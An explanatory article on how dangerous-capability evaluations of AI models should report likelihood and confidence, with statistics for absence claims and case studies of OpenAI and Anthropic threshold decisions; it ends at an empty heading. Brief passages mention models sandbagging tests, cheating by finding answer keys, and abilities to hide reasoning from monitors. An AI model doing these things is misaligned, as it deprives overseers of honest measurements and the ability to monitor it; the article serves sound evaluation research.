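# Reporting confidence levels and avoiding double counting in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

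## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation report claim?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or substantially help with, something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run their own. The results help determine which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tests for such abilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

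Reports on dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead by blurring what a model has demonstrated with what testers only suspect, or by counting the same evidence more than once. Both errors are easy to make because a report usually contains a chain of claims, from a score on some tasks to a decision about safeguards, and each claim adds its own uncertainty.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. In its account, whether AI makes a harmful outcome feasible for a particular actor depends on the money, expertise, materials and access that actor already has. The same model may help a trained team with a laboratory much more than a novice without one. Dangerous-capability evaluations deal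 with a system's capabilities, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes from its propensities, meaning how inclined it is to use those capabilities.

### Who runs the tests and where the results appear

Developers test first because they have the model before anyone else does. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel recommends what to do next, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

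Developers now commonly publish their pre-deployment results in a "model card" or "system card", along with basic facts about the model's training and possible limitations, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some also publish broader reports on risk and how they manage it. OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarize what it publishes for safety or intellectual property reasons, so the public system card may omit details that the internal panel saw.

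Government institutes publish their own reports. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, and in July 2026 it and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research specialize in evaluating AI models. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for the developer's final assessment to include findings from partner organizations and external evaluations. The same outside result can therefore appear in both the tester's report and the developer's.

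### Four kinds of evidence

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key. The model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which makes them a natural first pass. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote in 2024 that its automated assessments can be "broad but shallow" and point to where a deeper look is worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues note that a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates the score. The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data.

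In an agent task, testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, let it work through many steps, and score what it achieves. The standard example in computer security is the capture-the-flag exercise, a training format in which participants solve security problems such as finding hidden information.

A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. The comparison group normally keeps its existing tools, such as internet search, so that the trial measures how much the model adds to what people could do without it, which benchmarks and agent tasks do not measure.

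In an expert assessment, specialists probe a model and judge what it produces. Searching for weaknesses as an adversary would is called red-teaming. Unlike a fixed benchmark, experts can adapt to the model they are testing. But their findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and what tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

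OpenAI combines these kinds of evidence by first running automated "scalable evaluations", then using "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, to check what the automated tests appear to show. Results from different sources are harder to combine. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a unified testing framework, gives the example of a regulator who has one result showing that a model has knowledge of hazardous biology, another that a model complies under pressure, and a third that a model produces usable harmful protocols. The regulator cannot simply add these results up, because they come from different models, test procedures, scoring scales and samples.

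### From a score to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the developers' procedure to four steps. Evaluators identify ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. A hypothetical case shows what happens between the last two steps. A developer gives a new model 50 computer-security exercises, and the model solves 30.

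That count describes one test run. It is an uncertain estimate of the model's success rate on exercises of this kind, because 50 others might well have given 26 or 35. If the exercises are a random draw and their outcomes are independent, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of exercises. Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If the developer had fixed 50% in advance as the warning level, the score would be above that level, but the interval would extend below it.

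The next link runs from the score to an ability. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and those last three words carry much of the difficulty. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is always an inference about ability and never a direct measurement of it. The usual practice of averaging over questions assumes a simple model from the testing of humans:

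φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true one, and ε a random error that averages out to zero and has nothing to do with ability. Jo and Wilson hold that AI systems break this assumption, because their results also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the context. For question i they write:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

The added terms stand for the effects of phrasing (s), of settings such as the randomness of the model's output (r), and of context such as the standing instructions the model receives (g). Asking more questions reduces the random error but doesn't correct for a setting that pushes every answer in the same direction. Ability estimates also depend on the choice of test theory. Item response theory gives each question its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong from weak candidates, so two AI models with the same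 share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates.

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts, to bring out a model's full ability, and it can change a result a great deal. If a model solves an exercise in one attempt out of five on average, and attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). Both 20% and 67% are then correct figures for the same model and exercise. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, reports METR's finding that elicitation made much more difference on certain agent tasks than the step from one model version to another. The audit argues that a claim that leaves out how testers elicited the ability is really a claim about a test configuration.

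OpenAI aims to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, the company treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Models can also underperform in tests, and researchers have observed this behavior, known as sandbagging, in experiments. Scores can be too high as well. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in its evaluations of frontier models. A model that finds the answer key has not shown the skill being tested, so its score is not a lower bound on that skill.

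Testers cannot stage the harm itself, so they rely on proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous activity. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a failed proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real activity. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. Inferring danger from a passed test requires a different assumption, that no other important obstacle prevents the harm.

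Two biology studies that CSIS describes show that help with writing a protocol may not lead to success in the laboratory. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different abilities. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance of success. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), the success rate in the other group would be about 54%, not 94%.

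A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. *Common elements*, METR's comparison of developers' safety policies, finds such thresholds in all of them. They are defined by real-world outcomes, not test scores. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for cybersecurity at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The number of exercises a model solves doesn't directly show whether it meets that definition. The company therefore attaches "indicative thresholds" to its automated tests, which are scores that signal that a model *may* have reached the level, and leaves the finding to "holistic judgment". Its Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has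 not, or ask for deeper research. Sometimes the threshold itself has not been defined precisely. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, provided for a list of worrying capabilities whose exact thresholds were "not clear at present".

The last link is the decision about safeguards. A model at the High level needs them before release, and one at OpenAI's top level, "Critical", needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical designation in September 2026. The decision also depends on factors other than the model's ability. Work on safeguards starts once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. Heavy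 safeguards therefore don't prove that the tests demonstrated a dangerous ability. A model also goes through the chain more than once, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each move from research to internal use to public release. Details of the procedure may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

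### Likelihood and confidence

Two quantities describe the doubt that builds up along the way. Likelihood is how probable someone judges a claim to be, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are.

The probability of an event is different from how confident we are in that probability. Someone who has examined a fair coin and tossed it a few thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, and more tosses would barely change that estimate. For a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, with no reason to favor either side, the best guess is also 50%, but confidence in that guess is low, and twenty tosses could change it a lot.

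The same holds for a statement such as "there is a 20% chance that this model crosses the threshold". The figure may rest on several careful uplift trials or on one expert's afternoon with the model. Anyone who has to act on it needs to know which, because more testing would probably change the figure in the second case and probably not in the first. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists use official scales to separate how likely something is from how confident they are in that estimate. Unless a report separates the two, readers easily mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely". A statistician's "confidence interval" is narrower than confidence in this sense. The interval of 46% to 74% for the invented model covers chance alone, and would be the same if the elicitation had been poor or the exercises had little to do with real attacks.

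### Two errors, and what they cost

The first error is changing "might" to "can". Suppose testers write that a model might help a novice attack a hospital's computers, because it answered 80% of the questions on a security benchmark. They ran no trial with novices, but the report's summary reads, "The model can help novices attack hospitals." A health official with a limited security budget reads only the summary. Had the official read "might", they could still sensibly act on it if the harm was grave and the precaution inexpensive, but they would also know that a trial with novices was worth paying for and that its result could be a reason to change course. "Can" makes the question look settled. It also leaves the testers without a stronger word to use if a trial later demonstrates the ability.

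The second error is to count related tests as separate findings. Suppose another developer gives its model five biology quizzes that draw on one pool of questions, part of which has leaked into the model's training data. The model does well on each quiz, and the developer reports five findings of dangerous knowledge. If a model without that knowledge has a 20% chance of passing any one quiz, it would pass five independent quizzes with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if a single leak decides all five results together, the probability is still 1 in 5. A regulator deciding whether to hold back a release could reasonably act on 1 in 3,000, but would first need a different kind of test if the figure were 1 in 5. Similarly, if a single fault in the setup kept the model from answering, five failed quizzes offer little more reassurance than one.

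## What separates a confirmed capability from a suspected one?

A capability is confirmed when the model has demonstrated it under stated conditions that match the threshold's definition, and suspected when the evidence makes it plausible but does not demonstrate it. Developers rarely use either word. They write that a model "meets" a threshold, that they are "treating" it as if it did, or that they "cannot rule out" that it does. These are different claims and need different evidence, as do the statuses for capabilities that testers think are missing or have not looked for.

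| Status | Usual wording | Evidence it needs | What it commits the writer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | "meets", "reaches", "has" | The model did it, in conditions that match each part of the threshold's definition | The ability exists under those conditions, and others who repeat the test should find it |
| Treated as present for precaution | "treating as", "precautionary" | Results that make the ability plausible, and a harm grave enough to justify the cost of safeguards | A decision about safeguards that later evidence can reverse, but no claim that the ability exists |
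| Not ruled out | "cannot rule out" | Strong results that fall short of the definition, or tests too weak to settle the matter | The case for absence is not good enough; the likelihood stays open |
| Judged absent | "does not reach", "falls short of" | Failure, despite strong elicitation, at something the harm requires | The tests would probably have found the ability if it were there |
| Not tested | "makes no claims", or silence | None | No view either way |

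The phrase "not ruled out" is easy to misread. Taken literally, it applies to every model that nobody has tested, and it could mean a likelihood of 2% or 90%. It becomes informative when the writer adds the reason, such as that the model did alarmingly well or that the test broke down halfway.

The decision to treat an ability as present can be right even if the ability turns out to be missing. Suppose a model has the ability with probability p, and safeguards that cost C would prevent a harm of size H if it does. The safeguards are worth their cost when p × H > C, or p > C/H. If the harm is 50 times as large as the cost, a developer should act at any probability above 2%, which includes cases where the model most likely lacks the ability.

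### Five statuses for one model

OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, contain examples of all five. At first the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it later found that Astra had.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology, the level at which it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an indicative threshold, and Astra scored above the threshold on three. One of those three results depends on how OpenAI handled refusals. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63%, or 38 correct answers, against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, which gives an upper bound of 90%, or 54 answers. This is a sensible precaution, since a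 refusal can hide knowledge, but the 16 added questions don't show that the model knew the answers. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the three tests because they may have become too easy to separate strong models. It concludes that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and says laboratory trials may change that conclusion.

OpenAI is less careful in the card's summary, where it writes that Astra "reaches" both the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology. Someone who reads only the summary will think the biology capability was confirmed.

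OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology, which means helping an expert develop a novel threat or completing the whole engineering cycle without a human. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests that now bear on this level, narrowly on one (0.528 against 0.600) and by a wide margin on another (0.45 against 0.75). The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI based those for three of the tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

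The card's clearest example of "not tested" comes from the AI Security Institute. The institute measured abilities that could help Astra hide its reasoning from people monitoring it, but could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent. It did not test whether Astra successfully evades monitors, and it made no claim about how well overseers can monitor the model overall.

### Astra's move from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

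On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that preliminary test results and expert assessments were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Under its framework, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has strong protections. The second is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

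Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the encryption and monitoring around it, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. The status in August was therefore "not ruled out", with a precautionary designation.

On September 1 OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold. It published the evidence in that announcement and in the system card two days later. Some of it comes from automated benchmarks, including ExploitBench and a newer in-house version that OpenAI built because it feared the model had seen the old problems in training. OpenAI's own experts also supervised trials on real software, and Irregular, an outside security lab, contributed a third set of results.

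The supervised trials matter most because they come closest to the definition. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then monitored it for safety without offering ideas or steering the research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack after 29 hours. The experts later found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. It succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to succeed against the core of a hardened operating system.

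The evidence supports the "without human intervention" part of the definition well, with one small reservation. In the browser trial, humans noticed that the first target was too easy and sent the model back with a new instruction.

The evidence that Astra can attack "hardened" targets is mixed. OpenAI describes both of its targets as hardened. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The successes included unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but both results could be right if Irregular sets a higher bar for "fully hardened" than OpenAI does for "hardened", or if OpenAI gave the model more time.

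Showing that Astra can break into many hardened systems is harder, because OpenAI reports supervised results on two. Two successes would be informative if the targets were a random draw from all hardened systems. If Astra could break into a share r of those systems, its chance of succeeding on both targets would be r², which is below 5% when r is below about 22%. A model that could break into a fifth of the world's hardened systems could certainly break into many. But OpenAI chose the targets, and it gives no count of any others on which Astra failed. If it had tried ten and described two, the calculation would not hold. An internal test on 22 further targets, most with previously unknown flaws, adds some breadth, since Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But OpenAI says its security does not depend on that software, so those targets do not represent critical systems well.

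OpenAI publishes no breakdown for "all severity levels". The two supervised trials ended in serious compromises. A model capable of those can plausibly manage milder ones, but this isn't certain, because severity largely describes how much damage a flaw allows, and a mild flaw can still be hard to exploit.

OpenAI also does not state which of the two conditions Astra meets. Its plain-language version is a looser form of the first. It replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", and it omits the severity levels. The release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), uses the same wording.

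Better evidence on the second condition came later, when the AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed the exercise in all 11 runs that were not cut short, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. However, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. They therefore did not have to break in from outside, which is part of what "end-to-end" means.

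Astra has shown that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least one hardened browser and one hardened operating system with almost no human help. This is narrower than the threshold, which requires the ability to do so across "many" systems. That Astra can do this is a reasonable inference, and OpenAI partly signals that it is an inference by writing "we believe". Outsiders can treat the ability as confirmed for the targets OpenAI describes and as well supported for the full definition.

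The later model's card makes this checking somewhat easier. In its contents, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results bear on a decision. The summary wording has not improved. According to the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI again used one verb, determining that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, an ability it had judged absent in GPT-6 Astra in September. A finding that a model lacks an ability should therefore not be applied to its successor.

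### Precaution at Anthropic and an early warning at Google

Anthropic made the best-known precautionary designation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of stronger protections against misuse and model theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

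Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model on proxy tests for weapons-related work, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3, but it had not determined that Opus 4 needed it. The company said it might return to the lower standard if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. In the same report, it judged that Opus 4 did not require ASL-4, the next standard up.

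The results for Opus 4 were only part of the reason Anthropic applied the stronger protections to it. After launching its previous model, Anthropic had already decided to apply them to its next most advanced one, whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start improving them early. The safeguards on Opus 4 are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do.

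*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's new protections and argues that developers' early safeguards are "an implicit admission that the risks are real". Anthropic's statement is closer to an admission that the risks *might* be real. In September 2026, the company described Opus 4 as not capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. But the ASL-3 threshold concerns people with basic training, who may gain more from the same model. The later judgment therefore does not settle whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold, which Anthropic left open in 2025.

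Google instead set an alert to go off before a model reaches a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Newman and colleagues quote, Google reported that the model's cyber performance had passed this alert. The company considered it "possible" that revisions in the following months would reach the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

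The alert is mostly a forecast about later models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, it meant that the model had used up the safety margin but had not reached the critical level. The alert is therefore a poor basis for listing the model among those with a critical capability. Such lists quickly become inaccurate when someone treats an alert, a precaution and a demonstration as the same thing.

### CB-1 and CB-2

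Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could take the place of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

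Anthropic's wording for CB-1 has changed from card to card. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, described the threshold as "likely crossed". On September 1, 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the company would "treat" the new model "as having" CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Read strictly, this is a step down from a finding to a precaution. The change may be only stylistic, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic does not explain the new wording, so outsiders cannot tell.

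Treating a model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 requires stronger evidence that CB-2 is absent than that CB-1 is present. Wrongly assuming CB-2 is absent leaves a dangerous ability underprotected, while wrongly assuming CB-1 is present causes some inconvenience because the safeguards block some legitimate work.

Anthropic's evidence for this conclusion is mainly the models' weaknesses. Mythos Preview was good at combining knowledge from different fields but poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. More than a dozen experts probed it, and their median rating for how much it helped was 2 out of 4. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion follows if making a new weapon requires scientific judgment and the model reliably lacks it.

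The line between a confirmed capability and a suspected one has become harder to draw. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the same judgment rests on mixed results. The model saves experts a great deal of time but does not produce plans that they think would work. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes some of these results. Expert teams used the model on stand-in research problems in two scenarios. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it, and in the second, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the first scenario's reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

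The policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also include an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A "not CB-2" finding from before August therefore means something somewhat different from a later one, and a reader has to check the definitions before treating the two as a trend.

### The change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Under the policy behind the Opus 4 decision, the stronger standard applied if a model reached a threshold or if, in Anthropic's words, "we have not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company therefore had to act as if a capability were present unless testers had ruled it out.

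Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on such yes-or-no rulings and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, the company must discuss what that changes. The thresholds remain, as CB-1 and CB-2 show, but they are now one input among several.

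There is a good case for the change. Anthropic observed in 2025 that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated suite for AI research, so the company could no longer use a low score on the suite to rule anything out. Under a binary rule, a growing share of models would have been held to the stronger standard without anyone knowing whether they needed it. A yes-or-no ruling also leaves out how confident the evaluator is, which is useful to know. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

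Critics reply that the judgment has become hard to check. thezvi writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether the latest, slightly higher numbers cross a threshold. He agrees with most of the decisions, including the one on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, but he wants to know what kind of higher number would have changed the answer. If that isn't specified, a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without the company having a reason to stop at any single model card.

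Thezvi objects more strongly to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. One sign Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of its pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Days before the model's card came out, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Thezvi argues that such an estimate doesn't allow confidence either way. METR's figure was for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close. Under the old rule, an estimate that fell on both sides of the threshold would have counted as a failure to rule the capability out.

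The old rule had not produced clear judgments either. In February 2026, thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process for reaching such decisions was breaking down. The main loss in version 3.0 is that doubt no longer has an automatic consequence. Anthropic could have kept that consequence and still reported degrees of confidence, by fixing in advance what each degree requires.

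### Does the label matter once the safeguards are on?

When a developer applies the same safeguards to confirmed and suspected capabilities, the decision to act matters more for a model's immediate protection than the reason for it. OpenAI had isolated Astra and restricted its use more than three weeks before it decided that the model met the threshold. Opus 4 received ASL-3 protection without a confirmed capability, and Opus 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as a model that Anthropic judged to have CB-1 outright.

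Whether a capability is confirmed or only suspected determines what a developer must show to remove safeguards. Anthropic could have taken Opus 4 off ASL-3 by showing that the model was below the threshold. Had it claimed to have demonstrated the capability, it would first have had to explain what was wrong with that demonstration. Developers have reason to revisit safeguards because they also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Judging whether such a change is safe requires knowing what the model can do.

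Whether a capability is confirmed or only suspected in one model also affects how the next model is judged. Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, so any uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. Sometimes the uncertainty can't be resolved later. In February 2026, OpenAI "treated" its first model at the High level in cybersecurity as High. It has since retired the tests it used to assess that level, because models now score too well on them. If later writers record the model's capability as demonstrated, the tests that could have corrected the mistake are no longer in use.

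Other developers and outside readers need to know whether a capability is confirmed because they have their own decisions to make, and one company's safeguards do not protect them from another company's model. A rival can infer from a demonstration that the ability is within reach of current methods and that its own next model may have it. It can infer much less from a precaution. The difference can also determine how network defenders spend their budgets. After the simulated attacks by the two Astra models, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to take old systems offline and to regard any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This advice is expensive to follow, and it would have been much harder to justify if the finding had been only that the capability could not be ruled out.

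Safeguards can also fail, or turn out never to have been on. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This was a serious exposure if the models behind those exchanges could meaningfully help someone make a weapon, and mainly a failure of procedure if they could not.

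## When can a report say that a capability is absent?

A report can say that a capability is absent when testers have looked hard enough that they would probably have found it if the model had it. Even then, the finding only puts an upper limit on how often the model succeeds under the conditions of the test, because no finite number of failures shows that it would never succeed.

If a model completes a task without cheating, that shows it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget used in the test.

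### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model has an unknown chance p of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run of failures would be a remarkable coincidence. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the upper bound, U:

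(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives this formula as the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact method for success rates from 1934. For ten attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so a model that failed all ten could still succeed about a quarter of the time. The bound falls to about 5% after 59 straight failures and about 1% after 299. When n is above about 30, 3/n is close enough for a quick estimate.

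The "95% confidence" attached to these bounds describes how reliable the method is across repeated tests. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, about one in twenty series of 59 attempts would contain no successes, and testers who saw one of those series would wrongly conclude that the model's success rate was below 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker. At a success rate of 5%, someone who makes 59 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If failed attempts take little time or money and nobody notices them, 5% is a dangerous rate, and testers have to make more attempts than a patient attacker would. If each attempt takes months in a laboratory, a rate of 5% may be tolerable. Testers therefore need to base the rate they want to rule out on the threat, and set it before they see the results.

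### Testing for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this reasoning into a formal test. They observe that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. Their test is one-sided. It starts from the assumption that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold p₀, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the ability is absent. Testers run n independent trials and count k successes. They may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if a model at p₀ would have been very unlikely to succeed so seldom:

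P(k or fewer successes in n trials, if p = p₀) ≤ 0.05

With k = 0 this is the zero-success bound again. Allowing a few successes makes the test longer but fairer to a model that really is below the threshold. The chance that such a model passes is called the test's power. For a threshold of 5% and a model whose true rate is 1%, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that the model passes |
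|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Almost half the time, the shortest of these tests fails to show that the model's success rate is low enough, even though the rate is only a fifth of the threshold. With fewer than 59 attempts, no result could show that the rate is below the threshold. Twenty failures in twenty attempts, for example, cannot rule out a success rate as high as 14%.

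Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims made alongside them. The tests were too small to support the conclusions people drew from them, though the models may still have lacked the abilities in question.

Testers can save effort by checking the results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two possible success rates, the threshold p₀ and a lower rate p₁ that would count as safe, by keeping a running score:

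L = S × log(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here S is the number of successes so far and the logarithms are natural. If p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 1%, each failure adds 0.041 to the score and each success subtracts 1.609, so one success cancels 39 failures. Suppose the testers accept a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the ability absent and a 20% risk of failing to recognize that it is absent. Under Wald's limits, they declare it absent when the score reaches 2.77 and give up on that conclusion if the score falls to −1.56. A model that never succeeds reaches the upper limit after 68 attempts, compared with 124 for the longest test in the table. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is truly absent.

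The savings are legitimate only if the testers fix the limits in advance. A team that throws out every series containing a success and starts again will eventually get 59 straight failures from any model that sometimes fails. Some newer methods let researchers look at the data whenever they like and stop at any point, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, finds that at a given sample size these methods detect a real effect less often than a fixed test planned for that size.

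### Testing many capabilities at once

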